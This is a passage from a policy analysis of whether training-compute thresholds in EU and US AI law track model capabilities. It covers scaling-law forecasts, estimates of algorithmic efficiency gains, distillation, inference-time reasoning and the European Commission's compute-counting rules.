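Hooker cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, for her remark about small samples, but the study is also one of the best replies to her. Ruan's team collected test scores for 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new models. A family is a set of models that one developer builds in the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The team looked for the weighted combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models,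 and one combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation.

Within each family, this general score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90 percent of the variation. A line through three to five models nearly always fits well, so any single family is weak evidence, but the pattern appeared in family after family. It did not hold between families, because some developers got much more ability out of each operation than others. To account for this, Ruan and colleagues estimated how many operations a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. That estimate is useful, but it is calculated from test scores, and a regulator who has those scores doesn't need to infer ability from compute.

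Epoch AI's capabilities index applies a similar idea to newer models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and they estimate both together from 1,324 results, placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They did not use compute in these estimates, so they could check afterwards how capability relates to it. In three generations of Llama models, capability rose with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

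The American threshold is ten times the European one. If these slopes hold at that scale, ten times the compute adds between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are 0.32 units apart, so the gap between the two laws is about one noticeable step between OpenAI's models. The uncertainty about the slope is substantial even within Llama models, since a gain of 0.32 units takes five times the compute at the steepest slope and 14 times at the shallowest.

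A single score for general ability leaves out much of how models differ in particular skills. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests. It warns that comparing models of very different ages inflates such correlations, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. It also notes that a specialized model can score low on a general index and still be very capable in its own field.

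*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether models trained with more compute score higher. It analyzed about 5,000 existing results and added new tests of over 2,000 more models. Among models straight out of the main training run, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. The best scores achieved after further training, such as practice in following instructions, rose much more consistently with compute. This is good news for regulators, who usually worry about what somebody could get out of a model.

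Zhang and colleagues then drew, for each test, a curve that 98 percent of models should fall below, and checked it against models released over the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share below the curve was within two percentage points of the target. On competition mathematics, the curve kept rising as developers learned to get more from the same compute. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six tests, but even a flat line that ignored compute had an error of only 3.6. The researchers checked only levels of compute that the earlier models already covered, so the result supports interpolation over a short period but provides little evidence about models larger than those in the sample.

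Their results partly support Hooker's 2025 argument that bigger models are no longer reliably better, but how well scale predicts performance depends on the ability being tested. By the end of the period studied, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, which left larger models little room to improve on them. On a broad knowledge test they reached only 52 percent, and larger models still had a clear advantage.

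### Locating the point where an ability appears

To justify an exact threshold by ability, a regulator has to reason backwards, from a level of performance to the number of operations that produces it. The most encouraging results come from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, who ran 130 training experiments and predicted test accuracy directly from compute. Writing Q for accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, they used the formula

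−log Q = A / C^α

which produces the S-shaped curves that many tests show. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted models with up to 6.7 times more. The average error over twelve tests was 2 percentage points. It was smallest on a set of science questions, at half a point, and largest on school mathematics problems, at 5.6.

This is good evidence that accuracy follows compute when the developer holds the method and data fixed. But the largest of these models was trained with about 4 × 10^22 operations, 1/250 of the European threshold. The researchers also left out models that scored less than five points above chance, because their results were too noisy. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the formula covers only models that already have some of the ability. A regulator who wants to predict when an ability will first appear would have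 to rely on the excluded models' noisy results.

Predictions of what a model can do improve when they use more information than training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier scores during training and its errors on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for conventional S-shaped scaling laws. It needs data from a partly trained model, so it could not classify a model from planned compute alone.

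Failed predictions are at least as well documented as successful ones. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance fell as models got larger, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to tell, or improved suddenly. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. On a test of common sense, performance improved predictably in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices. In another case, no trend appeared only because the models were too similar to reveal one.

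The 39 percent figure and Apple's 2-point error are compatible. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they classed S-curves as failures, whereas Krajewski's team at Apple fitted S-curves. The Apple team also chose twelve popular tests and forecast less than one order of magnitude ahead. Together the studies suggest that forecasts can work well when the test is familiar, the method is fixed and the forecast doesn't reach far ahead, but a regulator would usually have none of these conditions.

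Ruan's team came closest to predicting when abilities would appear. Using only weaker models, they predicted where scores on four tasks known for sudden jumps would rise from near chance to high. The predictions from their published formulas held for models released afterward, including a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta. But these predictions relied on the general score, and the forecasts were much worse when the team used raw operation counts instead. Zhang's team found that, of the three main dimensions along which models' scores differed, only the first, general ability, clearly rose with compute, which may help explain why the forecasts from operation counts were worse.

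An error in a forecast score creates uncertainty about how much compute a model needs to reach that score. Suppose a regulator is worried about models that score above 60 percent on some test, the score rises by 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the best forecast is that models will reach 60 percent at 3 × 10^25 operations. The 12-point slope is realistic. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found a slope of about 12 points for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 17 for hard mathematics problems, with much more scatter. If the forecast score may be off by e points in either direction and the slope is s points per tenfold increase, the highest plausible number of operations is 10^(2e/s) times the lowest.

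| Possible error in the score | Width of the range if the score rises 12 points per tenfold compute | Width if it rises 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| ±2 points | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| ±4 points | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| ±6 points | 10 times | 1,000 times |

With an error of 2 points and the steeper slope, the answer lies between 2 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25, so the regulator could say with some confidence that it falls between the European and American thresholds. With an error of 6 points, the range runs from 9.5 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^25, which is as wide as the gap between the two thresholds. In general, the range exceeds a factor of ten whenever the possible error is more than half the slope.

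Many individual forecasts miss by more than the published average error. If errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within about 2.5 times the mean. With a mean error of 2 points, as in the Apple study, a single forecast could therefore be off by 5 points, which makes the range of compute in the example nearly sevenfold. With conventional scaling laws, which have a mean error of 3.56 points, the range is about thirtyfold. These figures assume that the forecaster has similar models to learn from. Errors would be larger across developers that use different data and methods.

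The flatter slope in the table matters most for new abilities, because compute is least informative about an ability just before it appears, when a regulator would most want a warning. As compute increases, scores on most tests rise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again near the maximum. Denain found that most models below 10^24 operations hardly did better than chance on GPQA Diamond. On that flat stretch, models with very different amounts of compute get almost the same score, so unless the forecast errors shrink as well, even an error of 2 points leaves a tenfold range of compute.

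## How better methods lower the compute a capability needs

Even if a regulator worked out exactly how many operations it takes to train a model with a dangerous ability, the figure would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. They filter their data better, adopt network designs that learn more from each example, and tune the training program more carefully.

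Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute produces with the methods of a given date. Despite its name, it covers better data as well as better algorithms. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2023, a developer using 2023 methods would have needed 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained today with 10^25. The model's effective compute is therefore 3 × 10^25, but the laws count only the 10^25 operations used to train it.

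### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for an ability halves every h years, an ability that took T operations at the start will, after t years, take

T(t) = T × 2^(−t/h)

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many after two years, or 1.25 × 10^25, which is just above the European threshold of 10^25. By December 2026, 37 months after Biden signed his order, the compute needed would have fallen about 25-fold, to 4 × 10^24.

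Because methods improve, operation counts understate how fast the leading models advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability also halves every eight months, efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year and effective compute grows about 14-fold.

To get their estimate, Ho and Besiroglu's team started from the scaling law that separates parameters from training tokens, and let the effective amount of each grow exponentially with time:

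L = E + A/(N × e^(ut))^α + B/(D × e^(vt))^β

The variable t is the number of years since a base year, and u and v are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. The team fitted these rates to hundreds of published models. If a model from 2022 predicts text better than one from 2018 with the same N and D, the difference counts as an effect of better methods. The formula covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements to the model.

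The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Anson Ho, the lead author, conceded in Epoch AI's 2026 review of the field, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this might be a devastating objection to his own paper. The economist Parker Whitfill had argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. With updated data, the estimate's 95 percent range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

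### Newer estimates and why they disagree

Ho, Denain and colleagues later used their common capability scale to measure progress in what models can do instead of in how well they predict text. Using the slopes from the Llama models, they calculated that leading models improved by about 0.3 units of capability a year beyond what growth in compute could explain. Dividing this figure by the average slope of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

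The division makes the result sensitive to how much capability compute is assumed to add. If compute adds less than assumed, better methods must explain more of the progress, and matching their effect would take more compute. The Llama 2 slope implies a fourfold fall in the compute needed, while the shallower Llama 3.1 slope implies a 20-fold fall. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction.

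Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level on an index of ten tests, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The slopes for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few models can badly distort the results. A critic suspected that two models built with unusually large amounts of compute were responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is more trustworthy.

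Experiments give a much lower figure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and removed known improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute each model needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their individual savings. The big exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its compute advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from eightfold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one.

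Gundlach's team extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho and Besiroglu estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. The team's figure relies on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. The team also did not test better data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

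If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the halving time h depends on the scale of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three quarters in a run of 10^25. Measurements on small models would then understate how quickly a threshold at 10^26 goes out of date. The finding also implies that progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, because some of the measured progress came from using old inventions at larger scale.

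| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 37 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
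| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

Ho's best guess covers all stages of training, and he gave it an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. He added that his numbers could easily change from one day to the next.

Some other figures are near the low end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* measured how fast the price of running open models fell after allowing for cheaper hardware, not how fast the compute needed to train them fell.

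Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Scher distinguishes catching up, where a developer reaches an existing level of ability with less compute, from progress at the frontier, where better methods produce new abilities. Catching up is easier because developers know the ability is possible and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. A regulator who has tied a threshold to a particular ability needs the rate of catching up, which is probably faster than the eight-month halving. Scher's critic also thought it was faster. In late 2025 he predicted that a test score that had just taken 3.8 × 10^24 operations would take about 3 × 10^23 a year later, a 13-fold fall, although he expected newer models' tuning for tests to exaggerate the fall.

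Progress may also have sped up since these studies. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined prediction errors that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that. More compute also lowers the error, so the curve does not isolate gains in efficiency. Still, it makes a rate fitted to models from before 2024 look even less reliable as a guide to 2026.

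### Hooker's small models

Hooker argued in 2024 that progress over the previous few years came as much from better training methods as from compute. Over the longer period from 2012 to 2023, compute contributed more, according to Ho and Besiroglu's figures. It grew by about seven orders of magnitude, while efficiency improved by a little over four.

Her most memorable evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B does far worse than Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, does worse than Aya 23 8B, which has 4.5 percent as many. But these comparisons are based on parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations, and a small model trained on a huge amount of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training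 tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so it can be estimated for models whose developers have published the token count.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |

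The comparisons with Falcon are accurate for Llama 3 8B, which used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, and for Gemma, which used a little over half. Cohere, where Hooker worked, does not appear to have published a token count for Command R, but the model would have needed 18 trillion tokens to match Falcon's compute. That is more than Meta used for Llama 3, so this comparison is probably accurate too.

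The BLOOM example is much weaker. Aya 23, another Cohere model without a published training-token count, has 8 billion parameters and would have matched BLOOM's compute after 8 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size released at about the same time, was trained on nearly twice that many tokens and used almost twice BLOOM's compute. Aya 23 may therefore have used more compute than BLOOM to beat it. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about two tokens per parameter, far too few by the standard that Hoffmann's team published in 2022.

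Hooker's chart of a public leaderboard has the same problem. It shows a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scoring below the best model under that size. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about twice as much compute as training one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, so some of the smaller models may have used more compute than the larger models they outscored.

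Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute gives better evidence for her point. Ho notes in a review that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge exam, although both took about the same number of operations to train. From this he derives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. That estimate would be too high if the newer model learned partly from the outputs of a larger one, which it may have.

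Hooker was right that models can improve without more compute, though one of her examples does not show this. But every model in the table was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so these cases could not show that a legal threshold misses a leading model. Evidence of that kind appeared in December 2026.

### Leading models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some took far fewer. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models.

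This matters for the American state laws because the operation count alone decides whether a foundation model is a frontier model. Some of the most capable models of 2026 apparently do not meet the definition. Anthropic might still be a "frontier developer", because one training run above 10^26 operations is enough to qualify.

The announcement also suggests that the most capable models are no longer reliably the ones trained with the most compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and put the growth of training compute at fourfold a year. At that rate, the range would have risen to roughly 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. Yet some of Anthropic's leading models are still within the 2024 range or below it.

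McCandlish said "most" and gave no figures for individual models, so the strongest ones could be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates training runs from hardware and prices, thinks the largest Claude models probably are. Nesov was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post reports McCandlish's clarification that the count includes training after the main run. Anthropic has not explained the rest of its counting method, including important details such as whether a small model's total includes the compute of a larger model that helped to train it.

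The announcement also does not measure a rate of progress, which would require comparing two equally capable models from different dates. It warrants some caution because a company benefits from a reputation for efficiency. However, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside, and he used the information to argue for a lower threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

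Outsiders had expected higher compute figures. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered his estimate after the announcement. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 operations but that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick's account as quoted on Willison's blog. If outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind recent closed models, studies that rely on such estimates have understated how fast methods are improving.

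A company can use a lot of compute even when the count for each model is modest. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's compute spending at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That money also pays for answering customers' requests and for experiments, including those that lead to better methods. A threshold on the training of a single model does not count the compute used for either.

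### The first dangerous model and the ones that follow

Better methods help the largest developers too. If two developers use the same methods and one has ten times the compute, it also has ten times the effective compute, however efficient the methods become. New abilities would then still appear first in the largest training runs, and smaller developers would reach them later. The largest developers' lead may even widen. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones, because the biggest improvements help most at large scale.

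By the drift formula, a follower with 1/k of the leader's compute reaches the same ability after a delay of h × log2(k) years. For k = 10, that is 27 months with an eight-month halving time and 12 months with Ho's best guess for the halving time. Actual delays can be shorter, because followers also raise their budgets and learn from the leaders' models. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best downloadable model was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities.

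Heim and Koessler defend thresholds partly on the grounds that models above the current frontier are the most important to cover, since they may be the first to have dangerous abilities. They also point out that a developer cannot evade a threshold simply by using less compute, because without better methods the result is a weaker model. They regard efficiency gains as natural progress, not evasion, and expect the link between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

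The first part of this defence is sound as long as developers have similar methods. McCandlish's announcement gives reason to doubt that, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If one company needs only a fifth as much compute as the others, a threshold has to be at least five times lower than the largest training run to be sure of catching that company's best model. As for gradual change, the EU's threshold had not changed by late August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. Over that time, the compute needed for a given ability falls more than fourfold at the slowest rate in the table above, and 100-fold at Ho's best guess.

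The Joint Research Centre's study pointed out that a threshold needs to rise over time to catch the first dangerous model, but fall to catch every dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, the largest run of its day. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they reach 2.5 × 10^27 operations two years later, and a regulator looking for the next new ability would want to raise the threshold 25-fold. If the compute needed for the old ability halves every eight months, it falls to 1.25 × 10^25 operations over the same period, and a regulator who wanted to cover every model with that ability would need to lower the threshold eightfold. After two years, the two thresholds would be 200-fold apart.

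Keeping up with the falling requirement becomes impractical after a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about treaties, since inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computers to detect the training of a model with a given ability. Hardware also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler priced a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024 and cited a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the halving of required compute every eight months, this lowers the cost of reaching the same ability to about $4.5 million in two years, which many companies and some universities could afford.

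A threshold fixed at 10^26 excludes efficient models, such as the leading Claude models that McCandlish described, and includes more and more ordinary ones as budgets grow and prices fall. Any model above it also stays above it permanently. Grok 3, the first model above the American threshold by Epoch AI's estimates, was one of the two that Scher's critic singled out as having made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute. By December 2026 it was almost two years old, yet it still counts as a frontier model under a definition that leaves out some of the best models of the year. Raising the threshold would exclude Grok 3 but also more of the efficient models, while lowering it would include those models but also many more like Grok 3.

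## What the operation count leaves out and how accurately it can be made

Better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations. A model can also become more capable through work that adds little or nothing to its count, because another model did most of that work or because it happens after training, during use. The count itself is uncertain, because a developer has to decide which operations to include and then estimate how many there were. For a model near a threshold, either step can change its legal class.

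### Late training and distillation

The main training run produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it further on sample requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both stages count toward the legal totals, but they usually add very little. Erben and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run for the largest Llama 3 model. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, they estimate that preference tuning took 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the model on which Tülu was built. The preference tuning raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

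Some developers use far more compute after the main training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly a fifth of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on these later stages, a shift Erben's team says it would not have predicted a year earlier.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The simplest way is to have the teacher write answers and use them as training text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its next generation of models, describes a more elaborate method. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. Then a single student wrote its own answers, and at each token the training program compared the student's probabilities with those of the specialists, using the measure

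D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token the model knows. D is zero when the two agree, and training pushes it down. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. Here the student also learns how likely the teacher considers each of about 128,000 alternatives, so it gets much more information from each token.

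The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in many subjects, and the finished model scored 82.9 without extended reasoning. Distillation produced only part of this gain, since the specialist models had learned a good deal on their own before it, and the test conditions may have differed. On a test of factual recall, the finished model scored 45.0 without extended reasoning, down from 55.2 for the base model.

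Hooker groups distillation with techniques that improve a model without adding to its training operations. This is true of the teacher's training, which legal counts can leave out, but the student's training does count. She also cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues for gains of 5 to 20 times. The figures refer to the extra training compute needed to produce the same improvement, and they describe models now several generations old.

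### What happens after training

A model can use tools if the software around it carries out its requests. The model writes a search query or a short program, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Retrieval works similarly, but the software supplies relevant documents without waiting for a request. A longer context lets the user give the model more material, up to a million tokens for DeepSeek-V4. Teaching a model to use tools and long texts takes some training compute, but each later use adds nothing to the count. At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Pro scored 37.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and 48.2 percent when it could search the web and run programs.

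Inference-time compute can make a bigger difference. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering performs another round of computation for every token, and it can build on earlier steps, check them and try other approaches. Developers can also have a model produce many answers and pick the best. DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, each with several reasoning settings. By the usual rule of thumb, the main training run took 9.7 × 10^24 operations for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for the smaller V4-Flash.

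| Test (percent correct) | V4-Pro, no extended reasoning | V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | V4-Flash, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 31.7 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 37.7 | 34.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| Repairing real software | 73.6 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| Factual recall | 45.0 | 57.9 | 34.1 |

On four of these tests, the smaller model with maximum reasoning beats the larger one without it, despite being trained with about a quarter of the compute. Factual recall is the exception, probably because reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned. When both models reason at length, the larger one, V4-Pro, is ahead on all five tests, so training compute still ranks the two correctly under equal conditions. Some of the benefit of reasoning also comes from training, because DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each reasoning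 setting, with different length limits.

Large gains can require very long attempts. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, though it had too few samples to estimate the rates precisely.

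Even these attempts take little compute compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter in use. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so 10 million tokens take about 10^18 operations, or one ten-millionth of its main training run. This figure excludes the extra operations needed to relate each new token to earlier ones in long texts. A user can therefore get much more out of a finished model with far less compute than its developer used to train it.

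In a September 2026 survey of inference-time governance, Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code. All three use training compute to trigger duties, and none uses inference compute. The comparison leaves out California, New York and Illinois, but their definitions of a frontier model also refer only to training. Once a model is in the EU's top tier, though, its provider has to evaluate the finished product, which can include how well it performs with long reasoning and tools.

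Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons longer, but he gives no measurement of this hundredfold reduction. The DeepSeek results show a reduction of at least fourfold on some tests and none on factual recall. Erben and colleagues leave inference-time compute out of their proposed count because they expect downstream users to adopt techniques that use it. That reason fits DeepSeek-V4 poorly because its developer built the reasoning settings into the model.

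### Deciding which operations belong to a model

Hooker complained in 2024 that none of the policies explained how to count compute. The European Commission (2025) answered many of her questions the following July, in an annex to its guidelines for general-purpose models. Its general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The definitions in the American state laws list stages of training to include but are much less detailed.

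| Counting question | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token | No rule by name, but counting the operations performed implies counting only the parameters in use |
| Ensembles, in which separate models answer together | No rule by name |
| Models made by merging or reusing existing weights | Include the compute that trained those weights |
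| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally |
| Synthetic data | Include the compute that generated it, even for discarded samples, unless the data is public |
| Training of a teacher model used in distillation | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning by another firm | The firm becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Leave out if only the lessons carry over |

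Mixture-of-experts models look like the hardest case but turn out to be fairly simple. Hooker asks whether to count all the experts (the parts among which the model divides its work) or only the active ones, and recommends all of them because the final performance depends on all. But during training, different tokens pass through different experts. Adding up the operations performed for every token therefore already covers the training of every expert. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

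6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.7 × 10^24

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give 3.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above even the American threshold, but DeepSeek never performed most of them. The Commission's shortcut formula uses the total parameter count, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer digits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. According to Erben's team, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers, so it seems reasonable that the Commission counts both kinds of operation equally. For experimental one-bit networks, the team suggests reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would cut the count for a model with 100 billion parameters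 and 15 trillion tokens from 9 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^23. This suggestion is less convincing because the team derived the discount from energy savings, which don't reduce the number of operations.

The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding reusable synthetic data, partly because the share of discarded samples varies widely, though they acknowledged that the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. As a result, the same text can add to one model's count and not to another's, depending on whether it was public.

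The two documents also differ on how to count compute for combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations. Erben's team would normally count only the largest contributor, which gives 10^25, because it doubts that combining models creates many new abilities. Under the Commission's rule, the developer adds up the compute behind all the weights, which gives 10^26. Both documents date from 2025, and one was commissioned to help apply the law, yet their totals differ by a factor of ten, as much as the European and American thresholds do.

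It is similarly unclear how to count the compute of an ensemble. Hooker worries that counting a single member would understate the risk, because ensembles often do better than any one model. Erben and colleagues reply that an ensemble mostly makes better use of abilities its members already have, and they would not add up the members' compute. Both can be right, since an ensemble might be more reliable without being able to do anything new.

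Repeated fine-tuning is the least settled case. The one-third rule compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model, but the Commission's FAQ does not explain how to treat a series of modifications by different firms. Developers often release models between stages of training, and others continue training them. Hooker points out that this makes it difficult to total the compute used over a model's whole history.

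A developer just above a threshold also has an incentive to exploit gaps in the rules by choosing whichever definition gives the lower number. Erben's team warns that each new definition can create such incentives, so regulators will have to keep revising the rules.

### One model on both sides of 10^25

V4-Pro shows how much a single rule can matter. Its main run took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent below the European threshold. Suppose the final distillation took another 10^23 operations and training the specialists took 5 × 10^23 in total. Together, these invented figures come to about 6 percent of the main run, a small share compared with R1's.

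The Commission's guidelines leave out the training of teacher models, so the total is 9.8 × 10^24 and the model stays below the threshold. A regulator could just as reasonably include the specialists, because DeepSeek trained them specifically to pass their skills on to this model. The total would then be 1.03 × 10^25, and the law would presume that the same model, with the same parameters and test scores, has high impact capabilities.

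### The size of the measurement error

Even when developers agree on which operations to count, they can estimate the total in two ways. They can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or multiply the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved in practice. In a sample of 23 estimates for models with enough published information, Erben's team found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

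The team proposes that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the hardware estimate for V4-Pro's main run were 1.4 times the other estimate, the two would be 1.36 × 10^25 and 9.7 × 10^24, and their geometric mean would be 1.15 × 10^25. That would put the model above the threshold even without counting the specialists. Averaging limits the effect of one bad estimate, but it can't correct an error that both estimates share.

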